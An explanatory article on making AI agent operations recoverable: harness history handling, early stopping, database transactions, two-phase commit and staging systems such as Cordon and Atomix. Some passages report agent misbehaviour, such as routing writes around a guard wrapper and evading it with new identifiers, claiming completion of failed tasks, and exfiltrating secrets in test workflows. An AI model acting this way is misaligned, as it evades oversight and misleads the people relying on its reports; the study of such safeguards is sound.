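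Without the wrapper, 6 of the 17 recoveries did harm. With it, 5 did, but the model sent most of its write requests around the wrapper. When the researchers blocked that route, 7 did harm. Differences this small are probably noise. The model kept giving old operations new identifiers, which explains well enough why the wrapper didn't help. In another version, the researchers themselves labelled the failed block's calls, and the wrapper flagged three repeats of finished work. The model got past the wrapper all three times by choosing a new identifier.

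A stronger model might do better, since GPT-5.6 Luna reliably reused the original key when Liu and colleagues gave it no other key. But in that test, Luna didn't have to recognize the same operation in a program it had just rewritten.

Alternatively, the harness can treat two calls as the same operation if they use the same function with the same inputs. Trofimov and Novikov tested this only retrospectively, by checking how many of the 132 harmful writes in the 30 harmful recoveries would have matched an earlier successful call. Between 100 and 118 would have, depending on how strictly one compares the inputs. The table shows how many recoveries would have been harmless if the harness had blocked the matching writes, assuming the agent didn't respond by changing the inputs.

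| Kind of harm | Harmful recoveries | Recoveries with every harmful write matched |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | 20 | 14 to 16 |
| Destroyed data | 4 | 0 to 2 |
| Wrong new write | 6 | 0 |

The same rule would also have matched at least 250 writes that the tasks required. An agent that empties a cart and then has an order rejected may need to add the same product again, and a rule based on content would flag this as a mistake. For the shop, a key made from the owner's name and the amount would prevent a double charge for this move, but it could also block a legitimate 50-dollar fee for moving the owner's second shop.

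Holding back a block's writes until the whole block succeeds would avoid having to recognize them afterwards. Trofimov and Novikov mention this option but didn't test it.

### When the record is wrong

The AppWorld recordings contain few recent models, but Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) used newer ones in the same environment in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They froze a run just after an agent had written to a database, then separately set whether the database contained the change and whether the agent's history contained a success or failure message. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued the run from that point. The table gives the share of tasks they completed.

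| | Success message | Failure message |
|---|---|---|
| Change is in the database | 49% | 38% |
| Change is not in the database | 28% | 45% |

Agents did better when the message was true, and they did worst when it falsely reported success. This pattern was clear in six of the eight models that Pakhomov and colleagues eventually tested.

When a write had added a row to a table but a message falsely reported that it had failed, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51.25 percent of runs, compared with 3.75 percent when the message correctly reported success. The false message stated that no data had changed, which is more misleading than an ordinary timeout, so a vaguer error might cause fewer duplicates.

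The models often found out that a change was missing even when the history contained a success message. With such a message present, they repeated the write in 53 percent of runs where the change was missing, compared with 10 percent where it was there. But they didn't always complete the task after finding out.

A second experiment by the same researchers examined how a harness should handle the record of a mistake. Harnesses often shorten or tidy an agent's history to save space. In the experiment, each agent was filling in a plan, such as a week of meals, and had saved a wrong entry. When the researchers left the mistake in the history and added a note with the correct value, agents got 66 percent of the next entries right, compared with 51 percent after a note with no useful information. When they rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value, the score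 fell from 50 to 44 percent, because the plan still contained the wrong entry.

Someone had to know the right answer to write the note, and a real harness may not have that answer available. Rewriting the history is avoidable, though. If the shop's copying breaks off, a summary that reads "orders copied" is worse than the untidy original, because the next agent may go on to delete the old database. The summary should record that copying stopped at order 6,000.

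Agents may also do better if something other than the model works out what the evidence allows. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, generate advice from the remaining obligations, each service's guarantees and the states of the world consistent with what is known so far. Across 58 paired trials, 30 runs with this advice ended in a completion that the evidence supported, versus 9 in the comparison group, and the runs with advice attempted fewer actions. The trials used task families that the researchers had already developed, so the advantage could shrink on unfamiliar tasks.

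### Stopping early with nothing broken

An agent can also abandon an operation even when every tool works, partly because of how harnesses decide that a run is over. According to a survey in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), OpenAI's toolkit for building agents treats a reply as final if it contains text of the expected type and no tool call. Under this rule, if the shop's agent deletes the old copy and then writes "Next, I'll reopen the shop" without calling the tool that does it, the run ends with the shop closed. Other frameworks end a run after a fixed number of turns, and that limit could fall between steps 5 and 6.

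*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model Qwen3.7-max stopped early in a research task with several stages. After about 65 seconds, it had written a hypothesis but had not written or run any code. It then output a message that it was stopping and was ready for its next instruction.

In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 46 long computing tasks, with a limit of about 90 minutes and partial credit for progress. Of 660 unsuccessful runs, 124 (19 percent) ended because the agent stopped by itself. In 14 of those, the agent had already earned at least three quarters of the credit. On one task, seven models each stopped with 80 to 87 percent of the credit and roughly 20 minutes left.

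Far more of the unsuccessful runs, 79 percent, ended because time ran out while the agent was still working. A harness that cuts agents off at a fixed time may therefore interrupt more operations than agents abandon, and a lock-in against quitting wouldn't prevent those interruptions.

Some models, like Claude Sonnet 4.5, stop early because they believe they are running out of room for text. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety". *Lost in Context* traces it partly to models misjudging how much text a task will need. The shop's agent could therefore stop with only two short steps left, even if it had plenty of room to finish them.

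Stopping early does less damage if the agent admits it, since the owner can then fix the problem, but agents often don't. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer service conversations with models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agent claimed to have completed the work in 45 percent of failed airline tasks and 47 percent of failed retail tasks, but only 3 percent of failed telecom tasks. The simulated customer could check the result too in the telecom tasks, which may explain the difference, although Advani cautions that one such setting can't prove it.

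Asking another language model to catch these false reports didn't work well. Advani tried five models as judges with several kinds of instruction, and all of them tended to accept a confident closing message as true. A simple program that counted words and phrases did better.

The harness can also write the report instead of the agent. Wang and colleagues found that a content filter at the model's provider had crashed 26 of 58 runs in one collection. In 25 of those runs, the harness then issued its own final answer.

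None of these studies measures how often an agent that stops early leaves an operation half-finished. The runs that Wang and colleagues annotated didn't change any outside system, and the long computing tasks ran in sealed containers, where an unfinished project does no harm. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with 184 tasks such as payments, bookings and emails across 17 simulated web applications. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82 percent when partial work counted, but it fully completed only 55 percent of the tasks, and only 36 percent of those that involved seven or more applications. Many tasks were evidently left partly done, but the scores don't separate agents that stopped early from agents that got a step wrong.

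One way to prevent early stopping is to have ordinary software, rather than the model, decide whether a run is complete. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026), a run can end as complete only if the software finds evidence in the record for every item on a list that the agent can't change. Otherwise the agent has to continue. When agents started from deliberately unfinished states, they stopped too early in 40 of 66 runs with an existing controller and in none with the evidence check. The check didn't keep agents from finishing. They completed 97 of 132 runs with it and 92 without it, and it added about one turn on average.

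Asking a model to check its own work was no better than taking its word for it. In a separate test, each method approved 252 of 288 flawed results, while the evidence check approved none. However, Liu had designed the flaws around requirements that the evidence check was built to enforce. All the tasks were artificial look-ups and calculations.

For the shop, the list would require a record that the shop is open and the email has been sent, so the agent couldn't declare the move complete after step 5. But if whoever wrote the list left out reopening the shop, the agent could pass the check while the shop was still closed.

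## Database transactions: all changes or none

A transaction is a group of changes that a database either makes final together or discards together. If the shop's agent copies the 10,000 orders inside a transaction, a crash at order 6,000 leaves no orders in the new database, so the next agent finds no partial copy to misread. In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), the database researcher Jim Gray traced the idea to contract law, where parties can negotiate for as long as they like but a signature or handshake binds all of them at once.

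Engineers expect four properties of a transaction, known by their initials as ACID:

- Atomicity means that either all of the changes take effect or none do.
- Consistency means that the changes take the database from one state that obeys its rules to another. One rule might be that every order belongs to a known customer.
- Isolation means that other users of the database don't see or disturb the changes before they are final.
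- Durability means that the changes survive crashes once the transaction has committed.

Gray listed three of these and described isolation without naming it. Suppose a reporting program read the first 6,000 copied orders and emailed the owner a sales total. If the copying were then rolled back, the total would count rows that no longer exist, and nobody could unsend the email. Databases therefore hide uncommitted changes, often with locks that make other transactions wait before touching the same data.

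Consistency covers only the rules someone has given the database. If no rule requires the new database to contain every order from the old one, the agent can commit a copy with orders missing.

### What the log contains

To be able to undo or finish a transaction after a crash, the database keeps a log of its changes. PostgreSQL's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)*, from the manual of a widely used open-source database, gives the basic rule: a change may reach the data files only after the log record describing it has reached permanent storage. For the shop's orders, this works as follows:

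1. The agent opens a transaction with the command BEGIN and sends the first order.
2. The database adds a record to the log with the name of the transaction, the row that changes, its old value (here, nothing) and its new value.
3. The database changes the row in memory. It copies the row to the data file whenever convenient, as long as the log record is already in permanent storage.
4. The same happens for each of the other orders.
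5. The agent sends COMMIT. The database adds a commit record to the log, waits until that record is in permanent storage, and reports success.

If the database server crashes at order 6,000, the data file might contain all of those orders, half of them or none. The log has enough information to correct the file. According to *InnoDB Recovery*, which covers MySQL's main storage engine, a restart first redoes logged changes that the data files lack, then rolls back transactions that were incomplete at the time of the crash. The shop's transaction has no commit record, so the database uses the old values in the log to remove all 6,000 orders.

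| When the server crashes | Commit record in the log | Orders in the new database after restart |
|---|---|---|
| While copying order 6,000 | No | 0 |
| After order 10,000, before the commit | No | 0 |
| After the commit, before the agent gets the reply | Yes | 10,000 |
| After the agent gets the reply | Yes | 10,000 |

The server can also crash again during the repair, so redoing or undoing a change twice must do no harm. Gray's solution is to store a version number with each piece of data. The database compares this number with the one in the log and skips any change it has already redone or undone.

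### Why the agent doesn't have to cooperate

If the agent crashes and the server keeps running, the agent's connection normally closes, and the server rolls back the open transaction. The agent doesn't need to run any clean-up code or keep a record of what it has done. Unlike a Stop hook, the database runs separately from the harness, so it can still undo the changes if the harness crashes. Closing the connection without committing also restores the old state when the agent changes its mind or the user interrupts it.

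This makes a transaction the strongest lock-in for changes within one database. A transaction gives the safe result if nobody does anything, whereas Norman's save prompt relies on someone reading it and choosing well.

But the agent has to open the transaction with BEGIN. Otherwise, PostgreSQL treats each statement as a separate transaction, so an agent that sends 10,000 separate insertions commits 10,000 times, and a crash after order 6,000 leaves a partial copy of 6,000 orders. A transaction also doesn't protect against an agent that commits too early. If the agent wrongly treats the job as finished and sends COMMIT after order 6,000, the database makes the partial copy permanent.

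The third row of the table shows another unknown outcome, but this one is easier to resolve than most. Once the server has finished with the old connection, the agent can look up any one of the orders, and if it is there, all the others are too.

### Two-phase commit across several databases

The shop's move might involve three databases: the new one receives the orders, the old one deletes them, and a third stores the setting that points the shop to its orders. Each can guarantee that its own changes are all or nothing, but one could commit while another rolls back. Two-phase commit prevents this by adding a coordinator, a program that collects a vote from each database and then sends them all the same decision.

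Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, set out the messages. In their version, one of the databases starts the vote:

| Messages | Who sends what | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Opening vote | The new database tells the coordinator that it is prepared | 1 |
| Request | The coordinator asks the other two databases to prepare | 2 |
| Remaining votes | Each of them replies that it is prepared | 2 |
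| Decision | The coordinator tells all three to commit | 3 |

That makes eight messages, or 3*N* − 1 for *N* databases. Before a database votes yes, it saves enough information to commit or undo its part even after a crash. The coordinator also saves its decision before announcing it. If a vote doesn't arrive in time, the coordinator tells all the databases to abort.

A database can abort by itself until it votes, but after voting yes it has to wait for the decision. Gray compares this to a wedding, in which the minister asks each partner and pronounces them married only if both say "I do".

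If the coordinator disappears after all three databases have voted yes, the settings database can't safely abort or commit. The coordinator may already have told the new database to commit, or it may have timed out waiting for a vote and decided to abort. The settings database therefore has to hold its locks until the coordinator comes back.

The databases could query one another for the decision. *Nonblocking Commit Protocols* (Skeen, 1981) gives a case where this doesn't help. The coordinator sends the commit message to one database, and then both crash. The surviving database can't detect that the other one committed.

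Skeen proves that a protocol can avoid this kind of waiting only if it meets two conditions. No participant can ever be in a state where another might already have committed but might also have aborted, and none can commit while another is still unsure that all the votes were yes. Two-phase commit breaks both conditions, because a database that has just voted yes can't tell whether the others have committed or aborted.

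Skeen's remedy is a third phase. The coordinator tells every database that all the votes were yes, waits for them to acknowledge this, and only then tells them to commit. If the coordinator crashes, a surviving database takes over. If that database received the message that all the votes were yes, it brings the other survivors up to the same point and commits. If it didn't, no database can have committed yet, so it aborts.

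However, the proof assumes that the network never fails and that a site can reliably tell when another has crashed. Databases that communicate over the internet can't count on either. Gray and Lamport instead replace the single coordinator with 2*F* + 1 coordinators, which can reach a decision as long as *F* + 1 are working. For example, three coordinators can still reach a decision if any one of them fails. Ordinary two-phase commit is the case where *F* is zero.

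An agent would make a poor coordinator, because it might crash or stop between the vote and the decision. In PostgreSQL, the command PREPARE TRANSACTION casts the yes vote. PostgreSQL's *Two-Phase Transactions* explains that the only possible next steps are to commit the prepared transaction or roll it back. Closing the connection no longer rolls it back, and the server's time limit for transactions doesn't apply. MySQL also leaves prepared transactions out of the rollback it performs after a crash.

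Crunchy Data's *PREPARE TRANSACTION*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual, warns that a forgotten prepared transaction keeps its locks and can in extreme cases force the database to shut down. It advises leaving the feature off unless a dedicated transaction manager is in charge. In March 2026, Chawla's *This adds a new GUC parameter that automatically rolls back prepared transactions* proposed a time limit on prepared transactions in PostgreSQL. This would free the locks, but if another database had already committed its part, the automatic rollback would leave the operation half-finished.

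### What a slow transaction costs

Gray was writing about airlines and banks, whose transactions lasted a second or two. An agent's transaction can last much longer, because the model may take minutes to produce the next command while the locks stay in place.

Long transactions also make deadlocks more likely. In a deadlock, two transactions each wait for a lock that the other holds, and the database has to abort one of them. Gray cites an estimate that deadlocks increase with the square of the number of simultaneous transactions and the fourth power of their size. If every transaction touched ten times as many records, deadlocks would be 10,000 times as frequent.

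In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this with pairs of agents doing office tasks and repairing a live computer cluster. Under two-phase locking, which is separate from two-phase commit, an agent locks whatever it reads or writes and keeps the locks until it commits. The agents averaged 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and each pair finished only 1.04 times as fast as the same two agents working one after the other. They tended to read widely at the start, and then each needed to change something the other had locked by reading it.

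Without coordination, the pairs worked about 1.5 times as fast as when the agents ran one after the other, but only 13 percent of the trials ended correctly. Lyu and colleagues also tried letting agents work without locks and restarting one whenever a conflict appeared. This was slower than running them one after the other and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. The researchers designed the tasks to conflict, so agents that seldom touch the same data would do better under any of these methods.

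Locking may still be the better choice when a wasted model call would be a greater loss than making agents take turns. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (2026), which tested GPT-4o in 900 sessions, recommends locking in such cases.

Even an agent that only reads can hold up a whole application. *All Your GUCs in a Row*, a PostgreSQL specialist's blog post, describes a session that reads one table inside a transaction and then sits idle with the transaction still open. Its weak lock doesn't block other readers. But a command to change the table's layout has to wait for that lock, and every new query on the table then waits behind the command, so the application goes down even though almost nothing is running.

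Agents aren't especially good at clearing such blockages. In a case from *DiagDBench* (2026), a long transaction was blocking other work in a film database. An agent spent ten rounds inspecting locks and cleaning up sessions but improved performance only modestly.

Database administrators can limit the damage with timeouts. One PostgreSQL setting ends a session that sits idle too long during a transaction, and another limits the duration of the whole transaction. begriffs' *Client Connection Defaults*, a copy of the PostgreSQL 18 manual, lists both as off by default. The blog post suggests allowing five idle minutes, while CYBERTEC's *idle_in_transaction_session_timeout* suggests 30 to 60 seconds, if that is longer than any legitimate pause.

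An agent that thinks for two minutes under a 60-second limit loses all its uncommitted work, and it finds out only when it sends its next command. If this happens after order 6,000 and the harness reconnects automatically without reopening the transaction, the agent carries on from order 6,001. The new database ends up with only the last 4,000 orders, although the agent's history contains 10,000 success messages. False success messages also hurt agents most in Pakhomov and colleagues' tests. A harness should therefore treat a lost connection as the loss of the whole transaction and start again from order 1.

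Some harnesses can't keep a transaction open between tool calls, because a transaction belongs to one connection and each call may use a different one. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a related bug in a system that used PgBouncer, a program that shares a few database connections among many clients. The system took a lock, closed its transaction and later failed to release the lock, without anyone noticing. An agent first suggested checking whether the release had worked, but the actual fix was to keep the transaction open so that the lock stayed on the same connection.

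### Which steps of the move fit

Most outside services can't take part in an agent's transaction. Gray describes a travel agent who books a flight, a car and a hotel. The customer thinks of the trip as one transaction, but each company commits its own booking, and the travel agent can't roll it back. A payment service has good reason not to offer outsiders a prepare step, since any client that disappeared after the vote would leave records locked.

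Gray calls an action "real" if nobody can undo it, as when a cash machine pays out money. Such actions have to wait until the transaction commits. Lyu and colleagues put payments and emails in this group.

The table assumes that the shop keeps its settings in a database, including whether it is open.

| Step | Can it go in a transaction? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop new orders | Only in one that commits straight away | Isolation hides the change from customers until the commit |
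| 2. Copy 10,000 orders | Yes | All the writes go to one database |
| 3. Charge 50 dollars | No | The payment service commits on its own |
| 4. Point the shop to the new database | Yes | It changes one setting |
| 5. Delete the old copy | Yes, if it only deletes rows | The database can restore rows until the commit, but not a server that somebody has wiped |
| 6. Reopen the shop | Yes, together with step 4 | Both change settings in the same database |
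| 7. Email the owner | No | Nobody can recall a sent email |

The first row shows a limit of putting every step in one transaction. If the agent closed the shop and copied the orders in the same transaction, customers wouldn't see the closure until the copying finished and could keep placing orders that the copy would miss.

The move doesn't need two-phase commit if the agent puts the steps in a better order. It can close the shop in one short transaction, copy the orders in another, and change both settings in a third. It can then charge the fee, send the email and leave the old copy alone for a few weeks. The copying and the settings change don't have to commit together, because a complete copy that nobody uses does no harm.

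If the agent disappears while the shop is closed, the old database is intact and anyone can reopen the shop. The next attempt should discard the leftover copy, because the first new order makes it out of date. But somebody has to notice that the shop is closed, since there is no open transaction for the database to roll back.

### One tool for the whole change

The usual way to keep a slow model out of a transaction is to give the agent a single tool that performs the whole change. The agent thinks first and then makes one call. Ordinary code opens the transaction, makes the changes and commits, so the locks last only as long as the database work.

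If the old and new order tables are on the same database server, such a tool could work without closing the shop. It would lock the old table, copy the orders, change the setting and commit, while new orders waited for a few seconds. If the tool crashed before committing, the database would release the lock and restore the old state, whereas a shop closed by an agent that then stops partway stays closed. The shop's software would have to check the setting again after the wait, or a delayed order could end up in the old table.

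The tool must also handle a lost reply. It can accept an idempotency key and save it in the same transaction as the move, so that either both are saved or neither is. The table that stores the keys allows each key only once. If a delayed first request and a retry arrive together, the database therefore lets only one commit, unlike the service that Retinraj simulated.

Another problem is that the facts may change between an agent's thinking and its action. An agent might count 10,000 orders, think for three minutes and then call the tool after two more orders have arrived. The tool should therefore count the orders again inside the transaction. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a purchasing prototype that works similarly. Software between the agent and its sources records the stock levels, supplier certificates, spending rules and approvals that the agent reads. Procedures stored in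 the database then control whether the purchase may commit. The simulated agents paused for only 1.4 seconds on average, so the facts had much less time to change than they would if an agent thought for minutes.

A single call isn't automatically atomic, as the leftover lock file in *UndoBench* showed. If the shop's tool moved the orders, charged the card and sent the email in one call, a crash could still leave the orders moved but the card uncharged. The tool's description should state which changes roll back together, because the agent can't see inside the tool.

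Transactions are also less practical for very large operations. Copying 10,000 rows is quick, but a tool that copies hundreds of millions could hold its locks for hours. MySQL's manual warns that rolling back an interrupted transaction can take three or four times as long as it had been running, and that nobody can cancel the rollback. If a crash happened an hour into the copying, the rollback could take up to four hours. The database accepts new connections during that time, but the old transaction's locks may block their queries.

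Someone also has to write the tool in advance, which makes sense for a company that moves shops every week. But an agent that works out its steps as it goes may need a combination of changes that no existing tool covers. It could write the whole transaction itself and send it as a single script, so that the database would hold its locks only briefly. The database would then commit any mistake in the script that didn't break the database's rules.

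## Holding an agent's actions back until the whole task can commit

A database transaction can cover the shop's orders and settings, but not the card charge or the email. Staging applies the same idea to a whole task. The harness records each action the agent asks for and holds it back until the task may commit. Changes to files and data go into a shadow copy that nobody else uses, and outward actions, such as the charge, wait in a list called an outbox. If the agent disappears before the commit, nothing outside the shadow copy and outbox has changed. When the agent finishes, ordinary software checks everything together, then either applies the shadow copy's changes and sends the waiting actions, or discards both.

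The table shows how the shop's move could work this way.

| Step | While the agent works | At the commit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop new orders | The shop stays open | Ordinary code closes the shop for a few seconds |
| 2. Copy 10,000 orders | The agent fills a new database that the shop doesn't use yet | The code adds any orders that have arrived since |
| 3. Charge 50 dollars | The charge waits in the outbox | The code sends the charge |
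| 4. Point the shop to the new database | The agent changes a copy of the settings | The new settings take effect |
| 5. Delete the old copy | The deletion waits | The code deletes the old copy |
| 6. Reopen the shop | The shop is still open | The code reopens the shop |
| 7. Email the owner | The email waits in the outbox | The code sends the email |

In the original plan, a crash after step 1 left the shop closed. Here the agent can crash at any point before the commit without customers noticing. The owner has a working shop on the old database and an unused copy of the orders. But the move hasn't happened, so someone has to start it again or continue from the staged work.

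### Cordon: prepare, validate, then commit or abort

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a staging system that sits between an agent and its tools. Cordon treats everything the agent does for one delegated task as a single transaction, even if the task takes many turns and retries. The transaction has three phases:

1. Prepare: The agent calls tools as usual. Cordon applies file changes to a shadow copy and puts outward actions in the outbox. It also records which earlier results each action depends on, for example that a message summarizes a log file containing a password.
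2. Validate: Cordon checks the changes, the waiting actions and their origins together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the operator's policy.
3. Commit or abort: If the task passes, Cordon makes the local changes real and releases the approved actions. If it fails, Cordon discards the changes and cancels the actions.

Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing as

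commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

Here *T* is the transaction, and *C*ₜ is the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy at time *t*. *E* is the set of outward actions, and *W* and *D* are the local writes and deletions. A transaction can commit only if it passes the check, every outward action is still waiting, and Cordon can still undo every local change.

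The agent has to see its own staged work. If it edits a settings file and then reads the old version, it may make the same edit again. Cordon therefore serves later reads from the shadow copy. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) follows the same rule for office documents and labels text extracted from an edited file as stale until the system refreshes it.

A shadow copy can also leave out too much. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of a Python program with an open database connection. If the copy includes the program's memory and files but not the database, the copied program stays connected to the real data. But copying everything takes a lot of time and storage. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) reduces both with file-system branches that share all unchanged files with the original, so creating a branch takes no longer for a large folder than for a small one. Cordon's prototype copies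 the working folder before running a command, and the copying gets slower as the folder grows.

Cordon can crash too. It keeps its records on disk and follows these rules after a restart:

| State at the time of the crash | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Cordon had prepared actions, but nothing had started to run | Cordon aborts the transaction |
| A command was partway through | A person has to review it, because the records can't show how far the command got |
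| Cordon was validating the task | Cordon validates it again |
| The task had passed, and Cordon was committing it | Cordon finishes if the staged files still match its written plan, and otherwise rolls back |
| Cordon had already sent an outward action | Cordon doesn't resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed |

### What Cordon's tests measured

Cordon's best-known result concerns policy violations rather than interruptions. Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows in which an agent does something harmful over several steps, such as reading a secret and later sending out a summary of it. The agent committed the harmful action in every workflow when it ran without protection, whereas Cordon intercepted the action before the commit in all 45.

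Adapters modelled on nine kinds of existing defence, such as prompt filters and sandboxes, were each tested on five workflows. Of the 45 cases, they intercepted 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only after the harm had happened. The 14 is a total across separate defences, so it doesn't show how well they would do together. The workflows also favour Cordon somewhat, because Chen and colleagues designed them around violations that become visible only across several steps.

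One of these cases is still relevant to half-finished operations. A cleanup command deletes many files in a folder where the agent has permission to work, so a sandbox allows it. Cordon checks the staged deletions together, finds that they exceed a limit, and aborts. A similar check could stop the shop's agent from deleting the old database after copying only 6,000 of the 10,000 orders, but only if someone had written a rule comparing the two counts.

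In a smaller test that comes closer to testing interruption, Chen and colleagues scripted five sequences in which an agent takes a bad step, the system rolls it back, and a check determines whether work can resume. They ran 15 trials without a live model. Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, left nothing of the bad step behind, and let work resume every time. Two common commands in the version-control program Git left a median of 73 differences in the files and never passed the check, mainly because they ignore files that Git isn't tracking. A more thorough Git clean-up passed 12 of 15 trials, failing when the bad step had changed a file's permissions.

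The speed matters less than the clean result, since an agent usually spends seconds or minutes on each step. Cordon also records changes as the agent makes them, so much of the work is done before anything goes wrong. Cordon was still running when it rolled back a bad step in these trials, so they don't show how well its restart rules work after a crash.

Staging doesn't seem to interfere with ordinary tasks. On one standard benchmark, agents scored 90 percent with Cordon and 87.5 percent without it. On another, they scored 100 percent either way.

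### Atomix: hold back only what needs it

Cordon puts every outward action in the outbox. Atomix, which Mohammadi and colleagues published in February 2026, instead handles each action according to whether it is reversible. Developers write a short adapter for each tool that names the data the tool touches and classifies its effects.

| Class | Example | When the agent calls the tool | If the task aborts |
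|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A refundable booking | The tool runs at once, and the agent gets the real reply | Atomix runs a compensating action |
| Bufferable | A change to a local file | Atomix stores the change and acknowledges it | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | An email | Atomix holds the call and replies that it is queued | Atomix never sends the email |

An optional fourth class covers services that accept idempotency keys and have a known outcome. Those calls also run at once.

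This makes Atomix easier for the agent to work with but weaker as a lock-in. If an agent disappears after making a refundable booking, the booking remains until Atomix cancels it. An adapter that treats the shop's fee as refundable would charge the owner at step 3, while one that treats it as irreversible would wait for the commit.

After the agent's last call returns, the harness seals the transaction. Any later attempt to add a read or action aborts the whole transaction. Without the seal, Atomix might commit the shop's move before the agent had added the email.

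A sealed transaction may still have to wait for earlier work by other agents. Atomix gives each piece of work a number, called an epoch, that marks its place in the order. The highest number among the reads and effects of a transaction *T* is *e*(*T*). Each resource *r*, such as a table or a file, has a frontier that shows how far the earlier work on it has finished. *T* may commit only when

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* has read or may change

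The harness may raise frontier(*r*) to *e* only after every transaction on *r* with a number below *e* has committed or aborted.

Suppose a support agent is cancelling a customer's order when the shop's agent seals its move. The cancellation is number 7 and the move is number 9. Both involve the orders table, so that table's frontier can't rise above 7 until the cancellation ends. The move has to wait because 7 is less than 9, even if the frontier for the shop's settings has already reached 9.

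Once the cancellation commits, the table's frontier can rise to 9. But the shop's agent has copied the order as it was before the cancellation. Atomix stored the table's version number when the agent read the table and now detects that the number has changed, so it aborts the move and schedules a retry with the current orders.

The rule works only if the harness advances the frontiers correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues made the harness advance them too early, all 200 trials committed in the wrong order, and when it never advanced them, all 200 got stuck. One hung agent can therefore block every other agent that needs the same resource until the harness gives up on the hung one.

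Atomix also doesn't check whether a task makes sense. In one test it committed all 22 invalid attempts, but it committed none after the researchers added their own check.

### How Atomix compares with other recovery methods

Mohammadi and colleagues tested eight methods on 30 tasks from a retail customer service benchmark, using GPT-4.1. Each tool call had a fixed chance of failing. Some calls failed before taking effect, some took effect but the reply was lost, and others timed out or ran twice. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it without leaving duplicates or other unwanted effects.

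A separate test used a real mail and message sink to count emails that went out even though the task had aborted. The table gives the main results.

| Method | Clean success, 10% faults | Clean success, 30% faults | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 of 500 |
| Checkpoint replay: restore the agent's saved state and run again | 63% | 53% | 200 of 500 |
| Try, then confirm or cancel each action | 40% | 3% | 0 of 500 |
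| Compensating actions | 37% | 7% | 400 of 500 |
| Locks, a log and rollback | 33% | 3% | 0 of 500 |
| Check for outdated data and retry | 23% | 7% | Not tested |
| No protection | 27% | 0% | 500 of 500 |

At the 30 percent fault rate, Atomix succeeded in 17 of 30 tasks and checkpoint replay in 16, a statistical tie. They also tied in a larger comparison with 114 runs each. They differ more clearly in how they handle emails. Checkpoint replay restores the agent's memory but can't unsend an email, and running the steps again may send another. Atomix sent all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones.

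Two other methods also sent no invalid emails, but only because developers had written special code for the email tool. Mohammadi and colleagues put this code at about 30 to 50 lines per tool, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter.

Atomix's large lead over most methods depends on the type of fault. When the only fault was duplicate calls, at a 10 percent rate, success rates ranged from 53 to 73 percent, and the unprotected agent did best. When the only fault was lost replies, Atomix succeeded 63 percent of the time and the unprotected agent 30 percent. Much of Atomix's advantage therefore seems to come from handling calls whose outcomes are unknown.

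Atomix's lead also shrank when failures came in bursts, as they often do in a real outage. At an overall fault rate of about 12 percent, Atomix succeeded in 67 percent of tasks and the unprotected agent in 60 percent. With only 30 tasks per method, the difference could be due to chance. The competing methods were simplified versions written for the study, so a mature commercial product might do better.

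Most of these tests broke tool calls but left the agent and Atomix running. In a small set of unit tests, the researchers killed the process at four points around a single database write, 50 times at each point. No write happened twice. In the 100 trials where the process died before the write, the write never happened, so the work was left undone rather than half-finished.

### Committing piece by piece

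In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) give a definition that doesn't depend on how a system stages its work. An agentic transaction is a finite sequence of steps, τ = ⟨*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ⟩, where each step *r*ᵢ = (*c*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *f*ᵢ) consists of the model's context, the action it takes and the feedback it gets. The transaction commits only if it meets the task's conditions and breaks none of the rules that must always hold. Otherwise the system has to roll back the transaction's effects or compensate for them.

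Sun and colleagues built a data analysis system that meets the definition only within each cycle of work, not across the whole task. In each cycle, the system explores the data, runs code and checks the result. If the result passes, the system keeps the cycle's files and saves what it learned. If the result fails, the system discards both and tries again. An interruption between two cycles therefore still leaves a partly completed analysis.

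On KramaBench, a set of 104 data science tasks, the system scored 74.6 percent, compared with 64.0 percent for Claude Code running on the same model. With a stronger model, the scores were closer, at 77.4 and 74.2 percent. On the benchmark's environmental science tasks, the system scored 90.0 percent when it discarded failed attempts and 78.3 percent when it let them affect the files and the agent's memory.

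This appears to conflict with Pakhomov and colleagues' finding that agents do worse when a harness removes a mistake from their history, but in that experiment the mistake remained in the saved plan. Sun and colleagues' system also removes the mistake from the files, so the history still matches them. A harness that discards staged work should do the same. However, none of these tasks involved an email, a payment or anything else outside the workspace, so the results provide little evidence about such actions.

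### When the next step needs a real reply

An outbox works well for the shop's email because nothing else depends on that email. Other actions produce something the agent needs. An agent booking a trip may need the price of the flight before it can choose a hotel, and an outbox's acknowledgement doesn't include that price.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they cost 1,600 euros. The agent cancels the hotel and can't get a refund for the flight.

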